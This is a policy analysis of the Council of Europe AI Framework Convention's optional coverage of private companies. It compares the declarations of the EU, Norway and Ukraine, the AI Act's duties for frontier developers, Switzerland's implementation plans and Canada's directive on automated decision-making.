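The draft opinion in Ævarsdóttir's report sets out three objections to treating companies differently. The treaty's requirements would be hard to predict, because each government could choose its own approach to companies. The different treatment also went against the principle that states must protect people from human rights abuses by private actors. And because private entities develop and deploy many AI systems, it created "a significant loophole".

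Defenders of the compromise can only partly answer each of these objections. The declarations and reports will show what each government has chosen, but a government can change its declaration at any time. States keep their existing duty to protect people from companies, but the treaty does little to clarify what that duty means for AI. Governments still have to address the risks that companies create, but they may rely partly on voluntary measures, even though the Assembly decided in 2020 that self-regulation by companies was not enough.

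Ævarsdóttir thought it unrealistic to reopen negotiations on the clause, so instead of trying to rewrite it, the Assembly urged member states to apply all the principles and obligations to companies when they ratified. In her report, she also counted on the Conference of the Parties, the treaty's supervisory body, to review states that chose other measures. She regarded the duty to report on companies as compensation for the split and hoped that peer pressure would lead to improvements, though peer pressure will work only if governments are willing to criticise one another.

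Three days before the talks ended, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, warned that limiting the treaty to public authorities and those acting for them would contradict its aim of applying across sectors. The final text does not exclude other companies completely, since it includes a duty concerning them. The Supervisor also feared that countries would apply the treaty's general provisions in different ways. That concern still stands, and the choice in Article 3 gives countries one more way to diverge.

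Other critics focused on the people companies might harm. The European Commission against Racism and Intolerance, a Council of Europe body, objected in 2022 that the stricter rules covered only the public sector. It considered discrimination by private actors "no less frequent nor damaging". The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions warned of "an important protection gap", partly because governments could use non-binding measures for companies. In an open letter of March 2024, civil society groups and academics argued that leaving out the private sector would give companies "a blank check".

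That last phrase goes too far, because companies remain subject to data protection law, discrimination law and, in the EU, the AI Act. The critics have a stronger case about risks that older laws do not address, such as those from training a very capable model, and about countries without their own AI statute.

Ævarsdóttir complained that the late compromise left no time to consult civil society and other observers, in contrast to earlier practice at the Council of Europe. The committee's chair, Thomas Schneider, had defended confidential meetings, arguing that delegates must be able to take positions without being quoted in public. That is a reasonable defence of private negotiation, but it does not explain why the full committee could not have had longer to examine the result.

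### Whether the compromise brought in more countries

Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped to negotiate the treaty, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). Five of them had signed by September 2025. The United States and Israel signed in the first month, and Canada, Japan and Uruguay followed. The United Kingdom also signed in the first month. These six include all five governments that had reportedly threatened to stay away, which signed after they got a looser clause.

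This is some evidence for the membership argument, but it does not show that they would have refused to sign a treaty with an opt-out. Even with the looser clause, six of the outside negotiators had not signed by that date: Mexico, Peru, Costa Rica, Argentina, Australia and the Holy See.

Ratification is the more important test, and the compromise has done badly on it so far. By mid-October 2026, none of the governments that had pushed for the split had ratified. Only the EU had, and it had argued for covering companies by default. Hoxtell thought in November 2025 that the United States was highly unlikely to ratify under President Trump, who had rescinded the Biden administration's executive order on AI.

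The split probably did not cause the delay. No European state had ratified individually either, and the negotiators could not have known in March 2024 who would win the American election that November. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom may still ratify. But the other parties will have the looser clause even if the United States never joins, because the treaty is hard to amend. This matters less within the EU, where the AI Act applies to companies anyway. In a country without a similar law, people depend much more on what their government decides under Article 3.

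### The data protection treaty as a comparison

The Council of Europe could have treated both sectors alike, as it had done before. Its 1981 data protection treaty, Convention 108, requires parties to apply its rules "in the public and private sectors", though a state could exempt certain categories of data files by making a declaration. The 2018 update, Convention 108+, also covers both sectors and no longer allows such declarations.

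Neither treaty binds companies directly, and nor does the Framework Convention. But under Convention 108, a government has to apply its data protection rules to a private insurer as well as a public hospital. It cannot leave the insurer to a voluntary code. The rules are also more specific than those in the Framework Convention. Stoyanova notes that Convention 108+ gives individuals a list of rights over the use of their data, and that the Framework Convention has no equivalent.

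Convention 108 covers companies, and countries outside Europe still joined it, including Argentina, Mexico and Uruguay. Jan Kleijssen, a former Council of Europe director who had pushed for a stronger AI treaty, cites the data protection and cybercrime conventions as examples of treaties that became global benchmarks, with parties on every continent. He hopes the Conference of the Parties can make the AI treaty a global benchmark too.

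The comparison also partly supports the defenders of the split. The United States, Canada and Japan never joined Convention 108, although all three have signed the Framework Convention. Data protection was also a more settled subject by the 2018 update, since many countries already had laws that covered companies. In 2024 few governments had a general AI law, and a treaty covering both sectors would have required many governments to introduce new rules for companies.

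## How the European Union, Norway and Ukraine chose to cover companies

Only three of the Framework Convention's 21 signatories had submitted an Article 3 declaration by 23 October 2026. Norway and the EU committed to applying Chapters II to VI, which contain the treaty's main principles and obligations, to private actors. Ukraine chose to take other measures. The remaining 18 signatories can wait until they ratify to choose.

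### The three declarations

On 5 September 2024, the day the treaty opened for signature, Norway declared that it would apply the chapters to "activities of private actors". This one-sentence declaration is the broadest of the three on paper because it is not limited to any type of company or any stage in the life of an AI system. The treaty's exclusions for research, national security and defence still apply.

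Ukraine signed on 15 May 2025 and declared, in wording taken from Article 3, that it would take "other appropriate measures" consistent with the treaty's object and purpose. The declaration does not mention a law, a regulator or a code of practice, so AI companies in Ukraine cannot tell from it what they may have to do. Article 3 does not require such detail at this stage, and Ukraine would not have to describe its measures until the report due within two years of joining. Ukraine also excluded the territory under Russian occupation until it regains control there.

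The EU did not declare its choice until it ratified the convention on 15 May 2026. Its declaration covers private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU, and is the only one of the three that names a law. In it, the EU commits to applying the chapters "through the implementation of" its AI Act and adds that other EU laws may contribute.

Both of the stricter declarations came from places that already had the AI Act or expected to adopt it, though three declarations are too few to establish a pattern. The EU had passed the Act before it signed the treaty, so it could promise to cover companies without new legislation. This suggests that a government's declaration may depend more on the laws it already has or plans than on the treaty.

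### Why no EU member state is on the list

On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories to the Council of Europe convention: 15 of the organisation's member states, five other countries (Canada, Israel, Japan, Uruguay and the United States) and the EU. Signatures were still arriving slowly. According to the change log in the database's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie en de mensenrechten*, Bosnia and Herzegovina signed in December 2025, Armenia in January 2026 and North Macedonia in May. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June (Council of Europe, 2026), and the total was the same in October.

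Germany, France and the other 25 EU countries are not separate parties to the Council of Europe's Framework Convention because the EU joined on behalf of all of them. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) sets out the legal reasoning. (This Council is made up of ministers from the member states and is separate from the Council of Europe.) Under the EU's founding treaties, only the EU may conclude an international agreement that could affect common EU rules or alter their scope. The Convention covers much of the same ground as the AI Act, so the ministers concluded that only the EU should become a party. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) had made the same argument. The European Parliament then consented to joining by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions.

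Under EU law, an agreement that the EU concludes also binds its member states, so a French ministry will have to comply with the treaty even though France is not a party. If the ministry fails to comply, the other parties will have to take the matter up with the EU.

The arrangement makes it harder for the treaty to enter into force. The treaty needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. Of the organisation's 46 members, 27 belong to the EU and cannot currently ratify on their own, so those three must come from the other 19. All of the 19 except Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have signed. San Marino's ratification would count as much as the United Kingdom's. If the fifth ratification came in December 2026, the treaty would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

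The Council of the European Union left one way for member states to join the treaty. If the EU cannot get 27 votes under the rules of procedure of the Conference of the Parties, the Commission is to propose that member states join alongside it. But the Conference will settle those rules only after the treaty enters into force, when it has a year to agree them by consensus, so member states joining this way will not help to reach the threshold for entry into force.

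The number of votes could matter for companies if the Conference considers whether voluntary codes are enough. With the minimum of five parties, an EU with 27 votes would have almost seven times as many as the other four combined. Because the EU has chosen the stricter option for itself, a government that relies on voluntary codes might object to giving it so much weight, although the 27 EU members would have just as many votes if they voted separately.

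Some websites wrongly report that the treaty is already in force. An August 2025 update to Werner's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (2024) gives 1 November 2025 as the date of entry into force and lists the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the countries that had ratified. The United Kingdom and Norway had only signed, and France had not signed. The Council of Europe (2026) recorded the first ratification, by the EU, at a meeting of ministers in Chișinău, Moldova, more than six months after the reported date.

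### What the EU's wording leaves out

The Council of Europe's list of activities in the life of an AI system begins with planning, data collection, development and testing. The EU's declaration omits all of these and refers instead to placing a system on the market, making it available and using it, all of which normally happen after a company has trained the underlying model.

The declaration refers to the activities of companies "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems, which can be read in two ways. On the narrower reading, the EU promises to apply the chapters only to selling, supplying and using AI systems. On the wider one, the words identify a group of companies, and the promise covers everything those companies do with AI, including training a model they later sell. The wider reading fits better with the AI Act, which requires some suppliers to document how they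 developed a product. But neither reading covers a developer that never supplies or uses an AI system in the EU.

The European Commission's 2025 proposal described the draft declaration as covering companies "placing on the market, putting into service, and using" AI systems. The final text replaces "putting into service" with "making available", which refers to supplying others. Under the AI Act, a company puts a system into service when it supplies the system for first use or starts to use it itself, so an employer that builds its own hiring program can do this without selling anything. The change probably matters little in this example, because the employer is "using" the program once it starts to screen applicants.

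The AI Act largely excludes the period before release. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on an AI system or model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, such as an employer trying out a hiring model on real applicants. Similarly, the treaty exempts research but not testing that could interfere with human rights, and this exemption also applies under Norway's unrestricted declaration. The practical difference between the Norwegian and EU declarations is therefore smaller than their wording suggests, and most of the gap in coverage of model training comes from the treaty itself.

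EU legislators kept to this approach when they recently added to the few AI uses that the AI Act prohibits outright, restricting developers when they supply or use a system and not when they train it. From 2 December 2026, the Act bans AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, if the provider intends this use or fails to take reasonable measures against it. A provider breaks the ban by placing such a system on the market or putting it into service. According to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the ban "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate or manipulate images.

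### What frontier developers must do under the AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. Providers of these models must keep technical documentation and give certain information to regulators and to the companies that build on the model. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from most of the documentation duties, unless the model poses a systemic risk.

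Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. Under Article 51, regulators presume that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train it. A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations per second would take about 790 years to reach the threshold, while 10,000 such chips would take about a month.

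The threshold is a rough measure, because better training methods can produce a more capable model with the same amount of computing. The Act therefore allows a developer to argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and allows the Commission to designate a model below it that the Commission considers equally capable. The Commission can also change the threshold without new legislation, unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

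Developers of models with systemic risk have four additional duties under Article 55:

- They must evaluate the model with recognised methods, including attempts to make it behave dangerously.
- They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including those that come from developing the model.
- They must record serious incidents and report them to the authorities.
- They must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attacks and theft.

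According to the European Commission, these risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, offensive cyber operations, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Framework Convention names none of them. A government could apply every article of the treaty to a frontier developer without requiring it to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons.

Some of the Act's duties begin before release. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will reach the threshold. Companies can often know this before training ends, because they plan large training runs and reserve the chips in advance. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes the duty as applying when companies "know they are developing" one of the most advanced models. This seems to conflict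 with the exclusion for research and development. Most likely, the notification rule is a specific exception for models that a developer intends to release in the EU.

The notification lets regulators ask questions early, but the developer does not need the Commission's permission to begin training or release the model. A developer that keeps a model for its own use may also dispute whether the duties apply, since the Act defines a provider largely by what it places on the market or puts into service. A recital, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's binding articles, exempts some purely internal uses but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Recitals can guide a court but cannot create a duty by themselves.

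Most large developers have also signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up for the Commission in 2025. Its chapters deal with transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. Under that chapter, a developer sets out in a framework how it will judge whether risks are acceptable, and it sends the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report on each model it releases. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the companies that signed, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

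Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but the duties in the Act are compulsory. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, so it has to show the Commission in some other way that it complies with the Act. Under the Framework Convention's looser option, by contrast, a company that did not sign a voluntary code might have no legal duty to meet.

### Enforcement and delays in 2026

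The duties on providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it and order a developer to reduce risks. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or have the developer withdraw it from the market. Providers that released a model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply.

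The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. Because the percentage applies to worldwide turnover, an American company cannot reduce its exposure by selling little in Europe. Lawfare ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI.

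Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests*, just before the change, that the European Commission would finally be able to investigate and fine companies. It is unclear how often the Commission will use these powers. It calls "technical compliance dialogues" its preferred first step and says it will continue them, reserving formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. There are good reasons for this approach, since methods for testing frontier models are still developing and a developer may be more open with a regulator that is not already preparing a fine. But outsiders have little way of telling whether private talks led a company to change anything.

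The AI Office has sources besides the companies' own accounts. It runs a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for firms that build products on someone else's model. A panel of 60 independent experts supports its work. These sources could help with a common weakness of AI rules, which is that the developer knows far more about its model than the regulator does.

While the model rules took effect on schedule, EU legislators postponed another large part of the Act. Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, put off the main duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready:

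| Type of high-risk system | Original start date | New start date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and asylum | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The EU ratified the treaty in May 2026 and undertook to apply Chapters II to VI to companies through the AI Act. Less than two months later, it delayed many of the rules that would put those chapters into practice. If the treaty entered into force on 1 April 2027, a private bank could use a model to assess loan applicants for another eight months before the high-risk duties applied to it. Applicants would still have some protection from discrimination law and from EU data protection law, which limits decisions made entirely by computer. But the bank would not yet need to follow the Act's detailed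 rules on human oversight and record-keeping.

The European Parliament's *Recommendation on the draft Council decision* (2026) describes the treaty as an international baseline and EU law as a higher, more detailed standard. This description is accurate for frontier models, since the treaty has no equivalent of EU law's systemic-risk duties or fines. It will be fully accurate for high-risk systems only once the postponed rules apply.

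The transitional rules also treat the two sectors differently. If a company placed a high-risk system on the market before the new start date, the Act's high-risk duties apply only if the system's design later changes significantly. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A hiring program released in early 2027 could therefore remain outside these duties indefinitely if only private employers use it, while its supplier would have to make a version for government departments comply. The Act also requires some organizations to assess how certain high-risk systems would affect people's fundamental rights before using them. This duty falls mainly on public authorities and private providers of public services, but it also covers some uses by banks and insurers.

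The Digital Omnibus strengthened the AI Office in one respect, by making it the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot. The office can inspect the company's premises, seal records and question staff. If the company refuses to cooperate, it can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. The office can inspect premises only in the EU, so it could not enter an American developer's offices or data centres in the United States.

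### The laws behind Norway's and Ukraine's declarations

Norway is outside the EU but adopts most of its single-market rules as a member of the European Economic Area (EEA). An EU regulation applies in Norway only after the EEA countries add it to their agreement with the EU and Norway makes it part of its own law. In June 2025, the Norwegian government published a draft law for consultation that would give effect to the AI Act. It aimed to have the law in force by late summer 2026.

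Norway declared that it would cover companies almost ten months before it published the bill that would put most of that commitment into law. Without that statute, the declaration depends on older laws. Norway's Personal Data Act carries over the EU's data protection rules, and its Equality and Anti-Discrimination Act covers private employers. Together, they could help a job applicant rejected by a biased program. But neither was written for frontier developers or requires a company to test a new model for dangerous abilities. Norway's commitment to apply the treaty's chapters to all private actors could therefore have little effect on model training, even once the AI Act's rules apply in Norway.

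Ukraine has taken a more gradual approach. In a June 2024 white paper, its Ministry of Digital Transformation proposed starting with voluntary tools and later introducing a binding law that would follow the EU's AI Act. The tools included codes of conduct, guidance for particular sectors, a method for assessing effects on human rights, and a supervised environment where companies could test products. The ministry argued that businesses needed time to prepare and that introducing strict rules too early could hold back a small industry. A group of Ukrainian technology companies signed a voluntary code of conduct at the end of 2024.

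This plan matches the declaration closely, and it suggests that Ukraine's looser choice may be temporary. Ukraine is a candidate for EU membership and would have to adopt EU law, including the AI Act, to join. It could then amend its declaration to apply the treaty's chapters to companies. The treaty sets no deadline for this, and the war and the pace of the membership talks could delay the change for years. Until then, a company that leaves the voluntary code faces no penalty under it, although Ukraine's general laws on personal data and discrimination still apply. A Ukrainian firm that writes targeting software for military drones would fall outside the treaty under either option, because the treaty excludes national defence.

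## Switzerland's plan to apply the treaty mainly to the state

Switzerland has signed the Framework Convention but has not yet submitted an Article 3 declaration. Its government has already said that the treaty will apply mainly to public authorities, and to companies only where their use of AI could affect people's fundamental rights. The government published long analyses of the options with its decision, so its reasoning is fairly easy to follow.

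### The decision of February 2025

On 12 February 2025 the Federal Council, Switzerland's executive, decided to ratify the treaty and incorporate it into Swiss law. It rejected a general AI act like the EU's. The government wants to make any necessary legal changes sector by sector, with general rules only in areas central to fundamental rights, such as data protection. Voluntary measures are to cover the rest, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page from the Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM). Federal Councillor Albert Rösti signed the treaty in Strasbourg on 27 March 2025, as Burkhalter notes in *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI*.

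In 2019 a government working group had found existing Swiss law broadly sufficient for AI. The Federal Council asked officials to look again in November 2023, and the result was BAKOM's *Auslegeordnung zur Regulierung von künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025). (BAKOM is OFCOM's German abbreviation.) It compares three approaches, each of which builds on the one before:

1. Keep amending individual laws as the need arises, without ratifying the treaty.
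2. Ratify the treaty, with either a minimal or a broader implementation.
3. Ratify the treaty and add product rules modelled on the EU's AI Act.

The first approach would have left businesses the most freedom. But each federal office would have dealt separately with shared problems, such as how to explain an automated decision, and BAKOM expected this to lead to gaps and contradictions.

The third option would have placed similar duties on the state and on companies, but would have required much denser regulation. Its main attraction was easier access to the EU market, but that also depended on Switzerland and the EU extending their agreement on recognising each other's product checks, which BAKOM thought impossible before 2028. Swiss firms that sell AI systems in the EU must meet the AI Act in any case. Copying the Act would therefore have burdened firms that sell only in Switzerland without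 immediately helping exporters. This is a good argument about trade, but it doesn't settle how much protection people in Switzerland need from companies that use AI.

### Minimal and broader implementation

The Federal Council chose the second approach. BAKOM had sketched what its two versions might contain:

| Subject | Minimal implementation | Broader implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Public register | AI systems that the state uses | Possibly companies' systems too |
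| Discrimination | Possible further measures, but no wider constitutional guarantees | Possibly stronger protection against discrimination by private actors |
| Risk and impact assessment | Public authorities and a limited group of private actors | More private actors and more detail, perhaps with an authority confirming the result |
| Supervision | Existing bodies, with new powers to investigate but probably not to issue orders or penalties | Possibly powers to issue orders or penalties |
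| Coordination | An existing office or a network of offices | Possibly a new office |

Under the broader version, companies would have duties similar to the state's. BAKOM acknowledged that the minimal version would protect fundamental rights less fully.

A member of parliament later asked which version the government intended. The Federal Council replied on 14 May 2025 that the rules would primarily affect state actors, and private actors "where necessary" if fundamental rights were potentially at stake. datenrecht.ch's *Interpellation Marti (25.3199)* reproduces the exchange. The Federal Council did not name a version, but its answer is much closer to the minimal one.

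Swiss officials were willing to apply the treaty to the state more broadly than it requires. The treaty lets governments leave out activities that protect national security. The Bundesamt für Justiz's *Rechtliche Basisanalyse im Rahmen der Auslegeordnung zu den Regulierungsansätzen* (2024), a legal analysis by the Federal Office of Justice, assumes that Switzerland would cover them anyway, including the work of its intelligence service. Swiss negotiators had also argued for covering these activities.

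The constitution also requires public authorities, unlike companies, to have a legal basis for what they do. An office can use AI to translate documents or draft minutes under its general mandate, but parliament must pass a statute authorising the office to use software to make or help make decisions that could seriously interfere with people's rights.

Switzerland's 26 cantons would have to implement the treaty in their own areas of responsibility, which include most of education. A canton's schools could therefore follow different rules from a federal office that uses the same software.

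### How a private company could be covered

Both offices doubted that self-regulation by companies would be enough to meet Switzerland's obligations. The Explanatory Report to the treaty allows voluntary measures for the private sector, but the Bundesamt für Justiz doubted that Switzerland could achieve the treaty's aims without some state action, which might consist of requiring companies to set up their own controls. A binding duty that restricts a company's economic freedom would generally need a statute rather than a ministry circular.

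The lawyers therefore assumed that Switzerland would apply Chapters II to VI to the private sector, the stricter of the two options in Article 3. But they limited this to cases where fundamental rights have horizontal effect, meaning that the rights matter between private parties as well as between a person and the state. If the government follows this advice, its declaration could look like Norway's but cover fewer situations.

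Fundamental rights in Switzerland mainly protect people against the state. Article 35 of the constitution requires the authorities to ensure that these rights, where suitable, also apply between private parties. They usually apply indirectly, through statutes or the way courts interpret them. The only constitutional guarantee that applies directly between private parties is equal pay for women and men.

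**The plan covers biased hiring tools.** The legal analysis describes a program Amazon developed to find the best job applications, which Reuters reported on in 2018. The program marked down women's CVs because it had learned from ten years of hiring decisions that favoured men. Leaving out the applicant's sex did not help, since the program could infer it from other details.

If a Swiss insurer used a similar tool, its relationship with job applicants would clearly involve a fundamental right, because the Gender Equality Act already bans direct and indirect sex discrimination by private employers, including in hiring. The Act also lets organisations sue when a case affects a considerable number of jobs.

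The treaty could help the applicant find out that software ranked her application, which would give her a better chance of using the rights she already has. Swiss data protection law requires that people be told about decisions a computer makes entirely by itself. If the tool only draws up a shortlist and a recruiter makes the final choice, the insurer can argue that this duty does not apply. BAKOM suggests extending the duty to partly automated decisions, even under the minimal version.

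An applicant whom the tool rejects because of ethnic origin is in a weaker position. The constitutional ban on discrimination binds the state, and Swiss law covers only some discrimination by private parties. The applicant might have to rely on general provisions, such as the civil code's protection of personality. According to the legal analysis, the treaty does not extend the effect of fundamental rights between private parties. AI rules that use this effect as their test therefore have the same gaps as existing Swiss discrimination law, unless parliament closes them.

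**A faulty robotic lawnmower falls outside the treaty.** If the mower cuts only half the lawn, the owner has a complaint against the seller under ordinary contract law. The same goes for a smart refrigerator that sets the wrong temperature. Pestalozzi's *Switzerland Sets Its Course On AI Legislation* (2025), a note from a Swiss law firm, explains that economic damage alone does not violate a fundamental right. But the same mower could raise a fundamental rights issue if its camera filmed the neighbours and sent the pictures to the manufacturer, because their privacy would be at stake. The Bundesamt für Justiz accepts that not every case has a clear-cut answer.

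Companies that sell AI to the state could also take on duties by contract. In *Switzerland to ratify Europe's landmark AI Framework Convention*, the law firm CMS expects public bodies to write the treaty's obligations into those contracts.

### Where a frontier developer would fall

A frontier developer that trains a model in Switzerland would be harder to classify than the insurer or the lawnmower company, because training affects different rights in different ways.

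Personal data is the easiest part. A developer that trains on people's medical records or private messages affects their privacy, and data protection law already applies to private companies. Bias is a less direct problem. According to the legal analysis, the treaty's article on equality also covers the development stage, including what goes into the training data. But a general-purpose model plays no part in rejecting job applicants until an employer uses it for hiring, and a rejected applicant's dispute would normally be with the employer.

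The lawyers' test fits dangerous abilities least well. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, it would threaten life and physical safety, which are fundamental rights. Yet the developer has no contract or other dealings with the people who might die, and the harm would depend on what a later user did. The test works best when a statute already governs a relationship, such as employment. It offers little guidance on whether a developer should check for a dangerous ability before anyone has used the model. Courts could develop the law here, and the Bundesamt für Justiz expects that rulings on states' positive obligations could widen the treaty's effect between private parties.

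The treaty's research exemption may also exclude the training stage, whether or not the treaty has horizontal effect. After a model's release, a Swiss regulator could ask how the developer had trained it only if the new law gave the regulator that power.

Parliament could go further and write a statute for frontier developers, since the treaty permits wider protection. The February 2025 decision neither proposes this nor rules it out.

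### Two strands of work as of October 2026

The government is pursuing binding and non-binding measures separately. On 28 October 2026 the Federal Council took note of interim progress on both.

The justice ministry is leading work on a draft law that will cover transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. OFCOM now expects the public consultation in spring 2027, later than the end-of-2026 target given in the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Regulation of AI*. After the consultation, the Federal Council must send a proposal to parliament, and if parliament approves ratification, voters can still demand a referendum.

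Switzerland is unlikely to ratify the treaty soon. This matters to other countries too, because Switzerland is one of the non-EU Council of Europe members whose ratification could help bring the treaty into force.

The five subjects of the draft law would suit the hiring case well. Supervision and risk assessment are the most relevant to a frontier developer, but their effect will depend largely on details the government has not yet published. A duty to assess risks could apply to whoever trains a model, or only to the bank or hospital that uses it. It could cover large-scale threats to life or focus on discrimination and privacy. BAKOM's minimal version would limit the duty to a small group of private actors. A supervisor without the power to issue penalties would struggle to make a reluctant company cooperate.

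The second strand consists of measures such as guidelines, industry standards, discussions with particular sectors and voluntary commitments. OFCOM is coordinating these and has so far presented a survey of what federal agencies are doing about AI in areas such as transport, energy, health and the media, and a guide that helps companies and trade associations write their own codes of conduct. The guide offers ready-made passages at three levels of detail and suggests a process for drawing up the commitments.

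The guide is for codes on the *use* of AI, so it is more relevant to a newspaper that adopts a chatbot than to the company that trained the underlying model. A company may write a demanding code, a vague one or none at all.

The main argument for these measures is speed. Laws usually take several years, and participants at a government advisory meeting in February 2026 thought it sensible to start with measures that could begin sooner, according to the Swiss Federal Administration's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026). They discussed ideas for self-regulation from the media and energy industries. Early codes could also give legislators some practical experience. The risk is that companies and officials treat the codes as a substitute for the law, although the government's own lawyers doubted that voluntary measures would be enough.

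### Criticism at home

Marti, a member of parliament, asked in a parliamentary question whether the government was about to weaken an already weakened treaty. Marti cited civil society groups that had accused Switzerland of helping to water down the text under American pressure. The Federal Council replied in May 2025 that it had achieved the aims of its negotiating mandate, especially harmonising international rules. It said the looser clause on companies took account of different legal systems and allowed more countries to ratify.

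Other defenders of the compromise have made the same argument about membership. The reply did not address Marti's point that the United States might never ratify, which would remove much of the benefit. But Marti also overstated the problem by saying that a minimal implementation would bind only state actors. BAKOM's minimal version includes some duties for private actors, though fewer and more flexible ones.

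Marti also asked about banning practices such as social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people by their behaviour. The Federal Council answered that its approach allowed for bans and for product safety rules in particular sectors, but that it was too early to name any. It did not exclude rules on training data either, though it considered the subject largely outside the treaty and said that officials were examining copyright separately.

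Business groups have pressed in the opposite direction. The business federation economiesuisse's *Gute Nachricht aus dem Bundesrat* (2025) welcomed the February 2025 decision because the decision relied on existing law with targeted changes. A year later, its *KI in der Schweiz* (2026) rejected any AI-specific legislation, above all on the EU model. This could cause conflict when the draft appears, because BAKOM had left open whether the new rules should go into existing laws or a new one, and even a short AI statute would be hard to reconcile with the federation's position.

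Unlike these disputes, a motion in the autumn 2026 session of parliament was mainly about the most capable models. Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat, and 14 co-signatories wanted the government to use the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027 to start work on a new international agreement on severe risks from especially powerful AI. The agreement would be legally binding and as ambitious as possible. The Federal Council partly shared their concern but opposed the motion in November 2026, as Inside IT reported in *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026).

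The motion asked the government to begin a diplomatic process that other countries would have been free to ignore, and it would not have required Switzerland to regulate any company. The Federal Council opposed the motion but can still raise severe risks in Geneva. Its plan for binding AI rules at home is to change the law in sectors such as healthcare and transport and to implement a treaty that largely leaves out the training of frontier models.

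## Canada and the United Kingdom: rules for government departments

Canada and the United Kingdom have both signed the Framework Convention, and both made AI rules for their own departments before they had an AI law for companies. The Canadian rule sets detailed duties for automated decisions, while the British one mainly requires departments to publish information about their tools. Both governments also promised to legislate for companies, but Canada's bill died in January 2025 and Britain had not published a bill by the end of that year.

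### Whom Canada's directive binds

Canada launched its Directive on Automated Decision-Making on 4 March 2019, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Ensuring responsible use of artificial intelligence to improve government services for Canadians* (2019). The directive comes from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees the federal administration. It applies to about 97 federal institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The directive places no duties on provinces, cities or private companies.

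A department must follow the directive when it uses a system to make, or help make, an administrative decision, meaning one that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Examples include granting a visa, approving a medicine and hiring a public servant. The directive applies even if an official makes the final decision. It also covers simple software built on hand-written rules if it replaces or assists human judgement.

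Whether the directive applies depends on what the software is used for, so it can cover one use of a general-purpose model but not another. A department must comply if an officer has a chatbot summarise a benefit claim before deciding it, but not if a colleague uses the same chatbot to brainstorm or draft a document.

There are several exclusions:

- The Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes, is exempt because of the law that created it.
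- The armed forces are outside the directive, although the Department of National Defence is not.
- National security systems are exempt, but the government encourages departments to comply as far as they safely can.
- Systems from before April 2020 are exempt unless a department significantly modifies them.
- Research and testing are exempt as long as the results do not affect real clients.

The last exclusion resembles the research exemption in the Framework Convention. It matters less because the directive covers the state's decisions, so it would not apply to a private company training a model even without the exclusion.

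### The questionnaire and the four levels

Before deploying a system, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The current questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The risk answers add up to a raw score of at most 169 points. If the department earns at least 80% of the 77 points available for risk reduction, it can deduct 15% from the raw score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the system's impact level.

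The table shows the main requirements in the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

| | Level I (0–25%) | Level II (26–50%) | Level III (51–75%) | Level IV (76–100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected impact | Little or none; brief | Moderate; short-term | High; hard to reverse | Very high; irreversible |
| Outside review | None | At least one expert | At least two experts | At least two experts |
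| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published details of the system | Notice and published details of the system |
| Explanation | General, for common results | Individual, after a refusal | Individual, after a refusal | Individual, after a refusal |
| Final decision | Can be automated | Can be automated | A human | A human |
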